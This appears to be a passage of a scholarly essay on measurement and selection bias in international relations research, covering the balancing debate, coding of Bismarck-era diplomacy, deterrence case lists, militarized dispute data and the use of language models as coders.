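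The Elmans accept this description but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that each state picked the strategy that seemed most likely to keep it safe, given its resources. Weak states turned to law because they were weak, which fits the neorealist view that a state's position relative to others shapes what it does. Neither side pursues a third reading, in which a union of small states against two large ones is a kind of alliance, and a coder who went by its form could code it as balancing.

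The wars with France are a harder case for neorealism, because France came closer to mastering Europe than any state had for centuries. Coalitions formed against it but kept collapsing. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795, Spain allied with France the next year, Bavaria did so in 1805, and Russia came to terms in 1807. Schroeder argued that governments changed their policies once they realised how strong revolutionary France was, and that the new policy was often something other than balancing. The Elmans stress his first point. If governments changed course because French power and intentions had changed, they were responding to outside pressure, as neorealists expect.

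The result here depends heavily on when the coder ends the episode. In late 1807 Britain was the only great power still fighting Napoleon, so a coder who looks at that year records a failure to balance. By the end of 1813 Russia, Prussia and Austria had all joined Britain. A coder who treats the twenty years as one episode can record a success, since a coalition eventually defeated France. Schroeder would not have found this sufficient, because he thought a valid theory had to explain how an outcome came about as well as predict it.

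Schroeder says that before the Second World War, Germany's growing power and political success led states to bandwagon, hide, stay neutral or appease. Several states that had joined Germany changed sides when it began losing the war. The Elmans again take the timing as support for their argument, because these governments changed policy as the course of the war changed, and Schroeder gives no evidence that domestic politics or particular leaders' misjudgements drove their decisions.

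That last argument is weaker than it looks. Schroeder's article covered three centuries to show which strategies states used, so he had little reason to discuss party politics in each capital. His silence about domestic causes doesn't show that there were none. When Belgium gave up its military accord with France in 1936 and returned to neutrality, for example, the German threat mattered, but so did the hostility of many Flemish voters and politicians to ties with France. A scholar who wanted to know which mattered more would have to read histories of Belgium. The Elmans were recoding one historian's summary, so in Lustick's terms they had a sample of one account for each episode.

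### What the Elmans concede

The Elmans' defence rests on separating neorealism as a whole from the theory in Waltz's *Theory of International Politics*. They describe neorealism as a set of shared assumptions from which scholars can derive several different theories. It assumes that states have no government above them, look after themselves, worry mainly about survival and choose policies they expect to bring a net gain. Waltz derives balancing from assumptions like these. Robert Gilpin, whom the Elmans also count as a neorealist, instead derives long periods in which one state dominates and the others put up with it because they think a challenge would fail. French hegemony from 1799 to 1813 is awkward for Waltz's theory but causes little difficulty for Gilpin's.

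They also think Schroeder exaggerates what Waltz predicted. Waltz did not claim that every state always balances, and his theory gives reasons why balancing can fail. When there are several great powers, a state may leave others to stop an aggressor (buck-passing), or a reckless ally may drag it into a war (chain-ganging). The Elmans use these mechanisms to explain the poor balancing before both world wars. Domestic politics can also hinder balancing, and Waltz expected states that repeatedly ignored outside pressure to suffer for it.

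Each of these qualifications is in Waltz's work, so the Elmans did not invent them to answer Schroeder. But Waltz himself held that Europe had several great powers throughout the period from 1648 to 1945. If this alone is enough to explain a failure to balance, no failure in that period can count against the theory. The Elmans do not go that far. They write that Waltz never specified how common balancing should be, but clearly believed that states in the aggregate would tend to do it.

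They concede that point, calling Schroeder's evidence that states do not generally balance "noteworthy and important" and accepting that it is inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions. They also think the evidence carries more weight because Schroeder searched widely instead of looking for one convenient exception. They advise keeping Waltz's theory until somebody has a better one, and in the meantime either amending it or working out the conditions under which it holds.

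One of their suggested amendments is to count threats from inside a country, so that a ruler who joins a powerful neighbour to defeat rivals at home is balancing against those rivals. This may well describe some rulers accurately, but it reclassifies cases of bandwagoning as balancing without any new facts about them.

### How the definition sets the score

The usual definition of balancing allows the same alliance to be coded in different ways, because the state that is becoming dominant and the one that seems most threatening need not be the same. In August 1805 Bavaria allied with France, which was becoming the dominant power on the Continent. Bavaria's rulers had good reason to fear Austria, which had tried to acquire their country twenty years earlier and invaded it that September. A coder who asks which state was becoming dominant will therefore enter the treaty as bandwagoning, while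 one who asks whom Bavaria feared most will enter it as balancing.

The table applies three tests to six decisions from the three episodes. The Elmans use the test in the last column to judge whether a case fits neorealism in general, but they do not classify all passing cases as balancing.

| What the state did | Arms or allies against the state becoming dominant | Arms or allies against the state it fears most | Responds to outside conditions for its own security |
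|---|---|---|---|
| Small German states appeal to law and seek their own union, 1785 | No | No | Yes |
| Prussia makes a separate peace with France, 1795 | No | No | Yes |
| Bavaria allies with France against Austria, 1805 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium drops its accord with France for neutrality, 1936 | No | No | Yes |
| Britain guarantees Poland against Germany, March 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Soviet Union signs a pact with Germany, August 1939 | No | No | Yes |
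| **Score** | **1 of 6** | **2 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

These six decisions illustrate the effect of a definition and can't be used to estimate how often states balanced. Several cells are open to argument. A coder who regards the proposed union of 1785 as an alliance would change the first row, and one who thinks Flemish politics decided the matter in 1936 would change the fourth. Still, changing the definition can raise the count from one case in six to all six without any disagreement about dates or treaties.

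### Schroeder's answer

Schroeder had only a few pages for his reply and did not defend his episodes one by one. He said the charge that he had misdescribed neorealism was not worth seriously contesting. He complained instead that the Elmans had claimed every tenable position for neorealism, which protected the theory from refutation but made it useless to historians. He compared the result to "the night in which all cows are black" and called it "Not even wrong", borrowing the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a hopeless idea.

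Schroeder also argued, more technically, that the assumptions the Elmans list are true by definition. Part of what people mean by a state in a system of states is that it looks after its own interests under pressure from others, so we learn nothing about Bavaria by finding that it did this in 1805. The Elmans had said that a policy of "other-help", in which a state cares about its neighbours' security as much as its own, would contradict neorealism. Schroeder replied that no state could behave like that and remain a state, and that historians could therefore never find the evidence that was supposed to refute the theory.

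A little arithmetic shows when he is right. Evidence favours one theory over another to the extent that the first theory made it more likely. Suppose that a strict version of Waltz's theory leads us to expect balancing in 80% of episodes, and a rival theory based on domestic politics leads us to expect it in 40%. (Both numbers are invented, since neither theory supplies one.) An episode of balancing then favours Waltz by 0.8/0.4, or 2 to 1. An episode of anything else favours the rival by 0.6/0.2, or 3 to 1. The first column of the table has one of the former and five of the latter. If the episodes are independent, the combined ratio is

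2 × (1/3)⁵ = 2/243

or odds of about 120 to 1 against the strict theory. For the last column the sum depends on what the rival theory leads us to expect. If its supporters also think that states nearly always respond to outside conditions for their own security, every "Yes" has a ratio of about 1, and six out of six is worth nothing.

But a rival theorist who believes that domestic politics overrides security half the time would find six out of six surprising, and each "Yes" would count 2 to 1 for the neorealists. The Elmans did say that a critic could prove them wrong by showing that governments, taken together, chose policies that were worse for their security than the alternatives, or that pressures at home explained more than pressures from abroad. Both are logically possible. Schroeder himself had described one example, England's entry into the Nine Years War against Louis XIV, and the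 Elmans agreed that domestic influences had clearly guided it. So Schroeder was wrong that the category outside neorealism is empty. His objection does succeed against the way the Elmans filled in the last column, since they put cases there without looking for evidence that would keep them out.

The Elmans were also inconsistent in how they treated motives. When Schroeder complained that neorealists get statesmen's motives wrong, they answered that motives are assumptions in Waltz's theory, and that a theory should be judged by its predictions. They pointed out that economists do not abandon their models because some firms fail to maximise profits. That position is reasonable, but the Elmans' own case for neorealism in general relies on Schroeder's descriptions of what states perceived and wanted. Historians should be allowed to use such descriptions against neorealism if the Elmans can use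 them to support it.

The argument continued after the exchange, although Schroeder had declared victory and announced that he was going home. In 1997 the political scientist John Vasquez used the Elmans' letter as evidence that neorealism was "degenerating". The word comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who applied it to research programmes whose defenders keep adjusting them to fit awkward facts without predicting anything new. Elman and Elman (1997) denied this in their reply, *Lakatos and Neorealism*, arguing that Vasquez had misstated Lakatos's criteria and confused the neorealist programme with the claim that balancing is common.

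It is fair to separate Waltz's theory from Gilpin's, but if neorealism can survive the discovery that states rarely balance, its supporters can't also cite the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler as evidence for neorealism in general. Those coalitions support Waltz's theory, or at least one proposition in it, while the years when no coalition formed support Gilpin's. A scholar who tests the two theories separately can learn something from either result, but one who tests "neorealism" as a whole can count both results as support.

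### Did Schroeder choose his episodes?

Schroeder had spent his career studying a long stretch of European diplomacy, so he was far better placed than most political scientists to judge what governments were doing in 1785 or 1805. He reported that several historians had written to him about the article and that none had criticised its historical interpretations, although he thought it quite possible to do so. But a few letters are a weak check on those interpretations. He chose the episodes and decided what each counted as, with no second coder and no list of all the occasions on which a European state might have balanced.

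How much Schroeder's choice of episodes matters depends on which claim he was attacking. If a theorist says that states always balance, a few clear exceptions refute the claim, however the critic found them. Schroeder often wrote as if Waltz had claimed this. But if the claim is only that states tend to balance, some exceptions are expected, and the critic needs to show how common they are. That requires a list of episodes compiled without regard to whether states balanced in them. The breadth of Schroeder's examples makes it unlikely that his exceptions are flukes, but it does not show how often states failed to balance.

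His interests could also have affected what he noticed. In 1977 he had criticised quantitative studies of the balance of power, and by 1994 he had long been arguing that nineteenth-century peace depended on something other than balancing. He cared especially about smaller states. Schroeder (1998), the published text of a 1996 lecture, cites the 1994 article among the works in which he had argued for the importance of "intermediary bodies" in European politics.

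Schroeder had good reasons to be interested in small states, because most states were small and many accounts of European diplomacy pass over them. But small states are the least able to balance. Stephen Walt, a neorealist whom the Elmans cite, expects them to bandwagon when a threatening great power is close by and no allies are available. The result can therefore depend on how many small states are counted. Suppose 3 of 5 great powers balance, and 3 of 30 small states do. The rate is 60% among the great powers but 17% (6 of 35) among all the states, so one scholar could honestly report that states rarely balance and another that great powers usually do.

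Schroeder's view of which states mattered affected his score, much as the Elmans' view of what counts as neorealist behaviour affected theirs. None of this shows that he picked episodes to suit his argument.

### Counting the coalitions

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson set out to compile a list of episodes by rule, covering five centuries of European history. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), they observed that scholars had rarely if ever tested systematically whether states balance against concentrations of power, partly because scholars could not agree what "balance of power" meant. Levy and Thompson looked for a proposition that nearly all the theorists and their critics could recognise, and settled on how great powers respond to a state that threatens to dominate Europe.

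That choice settles in advance several points on which Schroeder and the Elmans disagreed. It excludes the small German states of 1785 because they were not great powers. Hiding and transcending no longer need separate labels, since a state either joins a coalition against the leading power or does not. The researchers also compare the response with the size of the threat, so failing to combine against a leading power that posed a modest threat counts differently from failing to combine against Napoleon.

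In a later paper summing up this work, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) reported that great powers had systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but had not done so against leading land powers that were weaker. This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the one Waltz's readers often take from him, because being the strongest state in Europe was not enough for a coalition to form against it.

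Schroeder could be right about states in general and Levy and Thompson right about great powers. Their results could even agree about great powers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers divide the centuries into 100 periods, and the leading power comes close to hegemony in 10 of them. Coalitions form against it in 8 of those 10 periods and in 18 of the other 90. Overall, coalitions form in only 26% of periods, which resembles Schroeder's finding, but they form in 80% of the periods with a near-hegemon. Both figures are accurate, and which one a scholar uses depends on which periods he or she thinks the theory covers.

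Restricting the test to strong leaders selects cases by the cause, which is safe only if researchers measure strength without looking at how other states reacted. Soldiers and ships are reasonable measures, but a historian's description of a ruler as a menace to Europe is not. Louis XIV has that reputation partly because large coalitions fought him. A list of threats based on reputation would contain many rulers who had provoked coalitions and few who had not, so balancing would look more reliable than it was.

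The opposite risk is that counting coalitions will miss balancing that works by deterrence. A king who expects a coalition may decide not to expand. His restraint would be a success for balance-of-power theory, but it appears in the data as a period with no serious threat and no coalition.

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson later asked whether the pattern held at sea. They report that great powers balanced often in Europe but much less often against the leading power in the global maritime system. At sea, coalitions were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Their explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, and so frighten them less.

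Levy and Thompson's distinction between land and sea powers explains some of Schroeder's examples. He had pointed out that Germany did not balance against Britain after 1860 and feared Russia more. The Elmans attribute this at least partly to the confusion that arises when there are many powers. Levy and Thompson's explanation is simpler. Britain led at sea but had no army that could overrun Germany. However, the distinction limits the theory, and scholars drew it after they knew that no great coalition had formed against the United States when the Cold War ended. It is still more than an excuse, because Levy and Thompson gave a reason for expecting land and sea powers to differ and then looked for the difference across five centuries, most of which have nothing to do with American power.

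Political scientists who count cases on this scale still depend on historians, because nobody can go through the archives of every great power since 1495. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994), a dataset separate from the work on coalitions, covers wars in which the participants lost at least 1,000 lives between them. As is usual in such research, its information comes from monographs, encyclopedias and journals. The threshold is clear and anyone can apply it, but the number of dead in a sixteenth-century campaign still comes from a historian's estimate, and a war that no historian wrote about will not be on the list.

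The difficulty with alliances is less about survival than about purpose. Treaties usually establish who signed and when, so two coders should agree on a coalition's membership whatever they think of neorealism. But calling the coalition a case of balancing also makes a claim about why its members joined. England joined the alliance against Louis XIV in the War of the Spanish Succession, and a count based on treaties will include this as a great power combining with others against the strongest state in Europe. Schroeder held that England went to war for imperial, colonial and commercial gains. If he was right, the count is correct about what England did, but England's decision is counted as support for a theory that does not explain it.

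## Coding diplomacy as data: Bismarck's Europe and the deterrence crises

A count of treaties shows which states combined, but most diplomacy consists of smaller acts such as warnings, assurances and offers of neutrality. From about 1969, researchers at Cornell University tried to turn these into data as well. Richard Rosecrance directed their Situational Analysis Project, which focused on 1870 to 1890, when Otto von Bismarck ran German foreign policy.

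The researchers wanted to test ideas about the balance of power that critics had called vague and inconsistent. Healy and Stein (1973) examined seven testable propositions in *The Balance of Power in International History*. They found support for the basic assumption of structural balance theory, which holds, roughly, that a state gets on with its friends' friends and its enemies' enemies. In *Power, Balance of Power, and Status in Nineteenth Century International Relations*, Rosecrance, Alexandroff and Healy (1974) measured each state's power and standing.

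Schroeder (1977), in *Quantitative Studies in the Balance of Power*, called the research impressive and its conclusions sensible. But he thought the project ignored limits in its historical materials and that its indices of power and status were misleading in important respects. Three of the researchers, Alexandroff, Rosecrance and Stein (1977), replied in the same journal with *History, Quantitative Analysis, and the Balance of Power*.

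### From a sentence to a score

The project's staff read eight histories and listed every significant diplomatic event they found. Scalers then rated how much conflict or cooperation each event involved. The researchers added up the ratings for each pair of states and used the yearly balance to decide which states were aligned.

A crisis in 1875 illustrates these steps. France was enlarging its army that spring when a Berlin newspaper ran an article headed "Is War in Sight?" Soon afterwards a German diplomat, Joseph Maria von Radowitz, talked to the French ambassador about the case for a preventive war. France appealed to other governments, and Britain and Russia warned Germany against war. Alexandroff and colleagues point out that historians describe this crisis in similar terms, even though they disagree about what Bismarck intended.

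Suppose the scale runs from −10 for extreme hostility to +10 for close cooperation. (The scale and the scores here are invented.) One coder thinks Bismarck's government was behind both the article and the remark. Another thinks the newspaper acted alone and Radowitz spoke out of turn.

| German acts towards France, 1875 | Government behind both | Newspaper alone, diplomat indiscreet |
|---|---|---|
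| The newspaper article | −6 | No entry |
| Radowitz's remark | −7 | −2 |
| All other dealings that year | +3 | +3 |
| **Total for the year** | **−10** | **+1** |

The coders accept the same facts, but Germany and France are enemies in 1875 in one coder's data and on mildly good terms in the other's. The first row matters most because the second coder does not score the article as a German act at all, so anyone who later checks the scores will find no low score to question.

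Alexandroff and colleagues concede that assigning one alignment to a whole year hides shifts within it, and that some of their alignments rest on very weak balances. They list 1870, when France and Prussia went to war in July, among the years in which a weak balance produced a general cooperative alignment.

### Which events, and what they meant

Schroeder objected first to the sources. A historian mentions an event because it serves an argument, so a list of events from eight books would also reflect eight arguments. But Alexandroff and colleagues found that, after the main histories, each further source added only 1–2% to the list. If historians' arguments alone determined which events they mentioned, every new book would add a different set.

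That figure shows that the standard histories overlap, but not that the list is complete. Suppose 600 events each have a 60% chance of appearing in any one history, and another 400, perhaps about trade or the smaller states, have no chance. Four books would yield about 585 events. A fifth would add about nine, or 1.6%, and still miss the other 400. The increase would be just as small if those 400 events had never happened.

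The project's choice of books also makes the overlap less surprising. Albertini, Fay and Schmitt wrote about the approach to the First World War. William Langer wrote one of the eight books and edited another. None of the eight had a German, Austrian, French or Russian author or editor, and the interwar American books drew heavily on the documents that Germany published after 1918. The researchers had picked the titles from the American Historical Association's guide to historical literature. This was a fair way to avoid favouring a theory, but it favoured the books that American historians of the time considered standard.

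The deeper dispute was about intentions. Schroeder held that nobody can score an act without knowing its purpose. He imagined a man who takes a woman's hand, puts an arm round her, draws her close, kisses her and then steals the money from her purse. A coder who scored the acts one at a time would record four friendly acts and one hostile one.

Alexandroff and colleagues replied that Schroeder himself called Bismarck's aims a matter of hot controversy after a century of debate. If coders had to settle motives first, they would never score anything. They also thought the four friendly acts were partly friendly, since otherwise the acts would not have put the victim at ease, and the thief might still have fallen in love and left the money alone. Coders of diplomacy also know they are scoring "Austria" or "Britain" and can allow for its record, as they could if they knew the man was a thief.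 When the scalers did this, they agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.927.

The first part of this reply is strong, because a method that requires scalers to agree on what Bismarck was thinking will not produce data on him. The part about reputation concedes some of the objection, though. Scalers who discount a friendly gesture because of Austria's record are judging Austria's intentions, and they learned that record from histories. They probably also know what Austria did next. The high correlation shows that people with similar reading and training reach similar scores, but they would also do so if their books had misled them all in the same way.

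Schroeder also complained that the project missed inaction, which can be as deliberate as action. The researchers answered that they included inaction if somebody had discussed it, as when Bismarck offered France his benevolent neutrality over Tunis. Undiscussed inaction leaves no trace, and they saw no reliable way to decide which instances mattered. The rule is sensible for coders, but it leaves out cases in which a state considered a move, expected trouble and dropped the idea without saying anything.

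### Measuring what could be counted

The project's index of power, which combined 25 variables, did not rank Germany as Europe's predominant power in the 1870s. Schroeder found this hard to believe, since Germany had crushed France at the start of that decade. He thought the index gave too little weight to armed strength and ignored things like morale, leadership and geography.

Alexandroff and colleagues replied that in 1870 Russia had more than three times Prussia's population. France, Russia and Britain each spent about twice as much on arms as Germany in 1870, and one and a half times as much in 1880. Germany led in no purely military category, so giving more weight to military numbers would have ranked Russia first. They wrote that researchers could either leave out factors they could not measure, such as morale and leadership, or give up testing the theories.

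The rebuttal answers Schroeder's suggestion about weights but not his doubt about the ranking, because the index left out most of the qualities that won the war of 1870. Leaving them out is convenience sampling applied to variables instead of documents. The ranking also affects any test of balancing. In 1873 Austria-Hungary and Russia joined Germany in the Three Emperors' League. A coder could enter this as bandwagoning if Germany was the strongest state on the Continent, or as balancing against France if France still ranked higher.

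The researchers had two diplomatic historians and two political historians on the project, and they reasonably challenged Schroeder to say how he would make a quantitative study both valid and reliable.

### Fifty-eight crises or ten

The researchers in Bismarck's Europe coded thousands of small dealings, but most political scientists count fewer and larger events.

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled the best-known list of attempts at deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening consequences that outweigh the gains. Their list covers extended immediate deterrence, in which one state, the challenger, threatens a smaller one, and a third state, the defender, responds by threatening the challenger to protect the smaller state.

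In *What Makes Deterrence Work*, Huth and Russett (1984) tested a model on 54 such cases between 1900 and 1980. Deterrence tended to succeed when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. By 1988 they had revised the list to 58 cases going back to 1885 and coded 34 of them (59%) as successes.

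Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rechecked the cases and reported a very different result in *Deterrence* (1990). According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), they examined 67 cases from the two versions of the list, rejected 53, accepted only ten as genuine encounters, and set a few aside for lack of evidence. Of the 58 cases on the final list, they assessed 51 and discarded 41. They found at most two successes among the ten they accepted.

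In Lebow and Stein's view, 43 of the rejected cases lacked persuasive evidence that the challenger meant to attack, a credible effort by the defender to stop it, or both. They reclassified others as compellence, which means forcing a state to do something or to undo what it has done. In 1913, for example, Austria-Hungary made Serbia end its occupation of northern Albania. Lebow and Stein did the research themselves and asked students to code the cases independently, then met with the students to settle discrepancies. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it provides little evidence of whether an outside researcher would have coded the cases the same way.

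The two pairs of scholars disagreed, for example, about how to code Turkey in 1946. The Soviet Union was pressing Turkey over the straits that lead to the Black Sea, and the United States backed Turkey. Lebow and Stein cite historians who mention no impending Soviet attack and who treat the pressure as purely diplomatic, as Turkey did. Huth and Russett (1990) replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* that they had used British intelligence reports from the Foreign Office archives on Soviet troop movements that March. They considered Turkish and American views of Soviet intentions irrelevant, because only Soviet behaviour could show whether there was a threat.

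Each pair had reasonable evidence for its own question. Troop movements can establish that Moscow made a threat, but not that it would have carried it out. Turkey therefore counts as a deterrence success if the coding rule requires only a threat, but is excluded if the rule requires a serious plan to attack.

Definitions of failure vary as much. Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 as a failure of American deterrence, while Huth and Russett counted it as a success. The blockade went ahead, but no attack followed. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) found that Russett's earlier work counted the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, as a success, George and Smoke counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not consider it acute enough.

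### What the stricter rule removes

Huth and Russett rejected most of the recoding. They argued that scholars need rules they can apply without knowing how a crisis ended, and that Lebow and Stein had not supplied any. Documents on a challenger's plans do not exist for many cases. They also objected to counting only cases in which the defender showed resolve, since resolve is one thing that might make deterrence succeed. They wrote that a list restricted to serious attackers might suit a study of how leaders with strong motives misjudge risks, but that it was a biased sample for studying the success and failure of deterrence.

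Requiring proof that a challenger meant to attack can bias a list of crises toward failures of deterrence. Suppose the challenger means to attack in 60 crises, and deterrence works in 30 of them. When an attack follows, historians can prove the intention 90% of the time, because the attack left plans and orders. When the challenger backs down, they can prove it only 20% of the time. A coder who requires proof will therefore list 27 failures and 6 successes, which gives a success rate of 18% instead of the real 50%.

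The looser rule can instead make deterrence look more successful than it was. If 20 of Huth and Russett's 34 successes were bluffs by challengers who would never have attacked, the list should contain 38 cases and 14 successes, a rate of 37%. (This example is invented, like the numbers in the previous paragraph.) Huth and Russett removed some cases themselves because of this risk. They dropped Ethiopia in 1935 after deciding that Britain's naval measures had been precautions against an Italian attack on British ships. That left only one verbal warning to Italy, which they thought too weak to count as a clear attempt at deterrence.

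They thought their main findings held despite the changes. Their statistical model classified 78% of outcomes correctly in 1984 and 84% in 1988. Guessing "success" every time would have been right in 59% of the later cases, so the model did substantially better, though they had fitted it to the same cases.

*Practicing Coercion* later re-examined both pairs' codes by asking which conditions were necessary or sufficient for each outcome. It concluded that Lebow and Stein's data supported deterrence theory more strongly than its defenders' data did. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* offers a new list for 1895–1985, which uses tighter criteria and treats compromise as an outcome halfway between success and failure.

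The third category addresses a real problem, because a defender may threaten war while also pressing the state it is protecting to make a concession. If the challenger accepts the concession and backs down, the threat has prevented an attack but not a loss. Fearon argues that the usual theory of deterrence provides no way to decide how large a concession must be for a success to become a failure, because it models a crisis as a choice between attacking and not attacking, when governments are really bargaining.

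### States choose their crises too

Fearon also offers a reason why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. Governments have some idea of how the other side will respond when they decide whether to start a crisis. A challenger that expects the defender to fight will usually avoid a crisis unless it wants the prize very badly. The crises that happen despite a credible defender therefore involve unusually determined challengers, who are unlikely to back down in response to further threats.

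An invented example shows how this can reverse an apparent effect. Suppose 100 possible challengers face a defender they expect to fight, and another 100 face one they expect to give way. In each group, 10 are determined and 90 are opportunists who will back down if the defender answers with a threat.

| | Defender expected to fight | Defender expected to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Determined challengers who start a crisis | 8 | 10 |
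| Opportunists who start a crisis | 2 | 50 |
| Crises | 10 | 60 |
| Crises in which the challenger backs down | 2 (20%) | 50 (83%) |
| Possible challengers who never start one | 90 | 40 |
| Attacks | 8 | 10 |

Credibility helps defenders by reducing both crises and attacks. But a scholar who looks only at crises will see threats succeed 20% of the time for credible defenders and 83% for the others, and might conclude that credibility is harmful. By requiring credible threats and serious challengers, Lebow and Stein shifted their sample towards the crises of credible defenders.

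Fearon illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In the 1902–03 dispute with Venezuela over debts, German diplomats did not expect the United States to resist. When Theodore Roosevelt concentrated warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still argue over whether he was threatening war. In 1914 German leaders knew that Russia might well fight for Serbia and went ahead anyway, so Russia's signals failed even though they were more believable than Roosevelt's.

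Fearon picked the two cases to illustrate his argument, so they are a weak test of it. He had earlier used the 58 cases in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* to test hypotheses from a model of crisis bargaining, and called them the best data he knew of for the purpose. The low rate of success among Lebow and Stein's ten cases could come from the behaviour he describes, or from the difficulty of proving that a state that backed down had meant to attack. Ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

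### Deterrence that leaves no crisis

The bottom rows of the table illustrate a broader criticism by Achen and Snidal. They argued that books from the 1970s and 1980s that used case studies to condemn deterrence theory had broken ordinary rules of inference, and that the resulting tests were "so biased as to be useless". Scholars who study crises start with cases in which deterrence has already failed at least once, since a challenger has moved. When deterrence works best, nobody challenges the defender, so there is no crisis for a historian to write about. In the example, 90 of the 100 possible challengers to the credible defender never appear in the record.

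They considered case studies the most efficient way to find useful variables and to suggest generalisations that a theory ought to explain, and they did not want to abolish them. George and Smoke, whose book was among those under attack, welcomed this in their reply, *Deterrence and Foreign Policy* (1989), and noted that their critics did not treat deductive theory as a self-contained enterprise.

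One remedy is to study all pairs of states, including peaceful ones. The political scientist Erich Weede did this for states allied with the same superpower. But most pairs have nothing to fight about, and including them makes the effect look smaller. In Achen and Snidal's illustration, an alliance with the same superpower lowers the chance of war by 10 percentage points across the sample. If half the pairs never had hostile intentions, the whole reduction came from the other half, where it must have been 20 points.

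The conclusion that such studies understate deterrence holds only if friendly pairs are about as common among the allied states as among the rest. But states that share a protector are often friends already. Suppose an alliance has no effect, and that hostile pairs have a 20% chance of war and friendly pairs none. If 20% of allied pairs and 70% of the others are hostile, war will follow in 4% of the first group and 14% of the second. The alliance will appear to lower the chance of war by 10 percentage points.

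Another remedy is to follow the same two rivals over decades. Lieberman (2014), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, defends a book that did this for Egypt and Israel and for Israel and Hezbollah. He argues that Israel deterred Egypt between 1956 and 1967. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was under heavy pressure to confront Israel or lose his standing as leader of the Arab world, but he chose not to confront it. A study limited to the crises of 1967 and 1973 would miss those years.

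Achen and Snidal said case studies overlooked this kind of success, and the pressure on Nasser makes this example more persuasive than a period of calm would be. But Egypt had reasons for restraint besides fear of Israel. United Nations troops stood between the two armies for the whole period, and from 1962 a large part of Egypt's army was fighting in Yemen. To credit deterrence, a scholar would need evidence of what Nasser and his generals said when they considered war and decided against it.

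Lieberman also redefines deterrence success, counting some later challenges as intermediate successes because the challenger had learned from earlier defeats and chosen a more modest plan. Egypt's limited aims in 1973 are a plausible example of such learning. But a theory that can count a major war as a partial success is hard to refute, and Schroeder found a similar problem in the Elmans' version of neorealism.

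### When one case is enough

Scholars who use process tracing can reply to Achen and Snidal that they are not comparing outcomes, so missing peaceful cases cannot distort their results. This defence holds when the claim concerns the case itself and the evidence could have come out differently. For example, if a Soviet file from 1946 contained an order to attack Turkey, followed by a minute cancelling it because of an American warning, that would show that deterrence succeeded in Turkey, without evidence from other crises. If the minute gave a bad harvest as the reason, it would count against deterrence just as clearly.

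Tracing a decision also requires that the surviving documents do not favour one answer. A government that yields to a threat has good reason to record that it never meant to attack, while one that goes to war will produce orders, maps and timetables. If Soviet archives stay closed, a scholar can infer very little from the absence of an attack plan. Tracing the decision does not correct this bias, because the selection affects the evidence within the case.

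The defence does not cover Lebow and Stein's remark that successes of immediate deterrence "tend to be uncommon, partial, and tenuous". A scholar could accept their account of all ten crises and still reject this remark, because whether successes are uncommon depends on the 57 crises they excluded and on the confrontations that never began.

### Auditing the data, and automating it

Deterrence lists are small enough for two people to recheck, but the Correlates of War project's data on militarized interstate disputes are much larger. These data cover threats, displays and uses of force between states, and many studies of war depend on them. Douglas Gibler, Steven Miller and Erin Little checked the disputes against historical sources and proposed thousands of revisions. Some entries had no support in the historical record, and others did not meet the dataset's own coding rules.

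Glenn Palmer and three colleagues reviewed a minority of the changes. According to PoliSciData's *Small Coding Changes, Big Consequences for CoW MID Findings*, they agreed with most of these but argued that none of the changes, including those they had not reviewed, would alter scientific findings. Gibler, Miller and Little replied that researchers should remove disputes nobody can substantiate.

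The effect of false entries on a finding depends on which cases they involve. Suppose a list has 100 disputes between democracies and 900 between other pairs, and 100 of the entries are false. If the errors are spread evenly, 90 and 810 remain, and the ratio is still nine to one. If 40 of the false entries involve two democracies, perhaps because a free press reports trivial incidents that other countries would conceal, 60 and 840 remain, and the ratio rises to fourteen to one. Researchers who agree on most of the individual corrections therefore still have to rerun each published test on the corrected data to learn whether its result changes.

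Language models can now do the scalers' work in a fraction of the time, but this alone would not address source selection. A model that read Rosecrance's eight histories would still produce scores from only those eight. If it gave the same scores on a second run, that would be evidence only of reliability, in the same sense as the 0.927 correlation. Speed also creates a new opportunity for selection, because a researcher can try a dozen versions of the instructions in an afternoon and keep the one that suits the theory, much as a theorist can choose among historians.

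The low cost of coding with a model could help a researcher who settles the list of books and the instructions in advance. The Cornell team could not have coded fifty histories in six languages. With a model, a researcher could score the crisis of 1875 separately from German, French, British and Russian accounts and publish all the results. The books would still have to be digitised, which favours well-known works and rich countries' libraries.

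A model's training data probably also included many accounts of the crisis, so its score for a passage may partly reflect what other historians wrote. Researchers could check for this by having it score passages from two histories that disagree sharply about Bismarck. If the scores were nearly identical, the model would probably be scoring the event from its training data rather than from the passages, and adding more books would not add evidence.

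## The origins of the First World War: theory tied to one school of historians

Whether a person or a language model does the coding, the scores depend on the histories used, and historians revise their histories. A theory based on one generation's books can therefore lose its support without anyone retesting it. The First World War is the clearest example, partly because political scientists use it so often. Mukharji and Zeckhauser repeat a joke in the profession that anyone with a theory of what causes war should use this war as a supporting case.

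The war is also an awkward test case for defensive realism, which holds that most states want to keep what they have, and that wars often start because one state's precautions frighten its neighbours (the security dilemma). Keir Lieber, a political scientist, pointed out that the theory's main ideas came largely from this one war, and that scholars then tested them against evidence from the same war. If historians were wrong about 1914, the theory loses both the history that inspired it and one of its main tests. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, argued that this had happened.

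### Accident, gamble or plan

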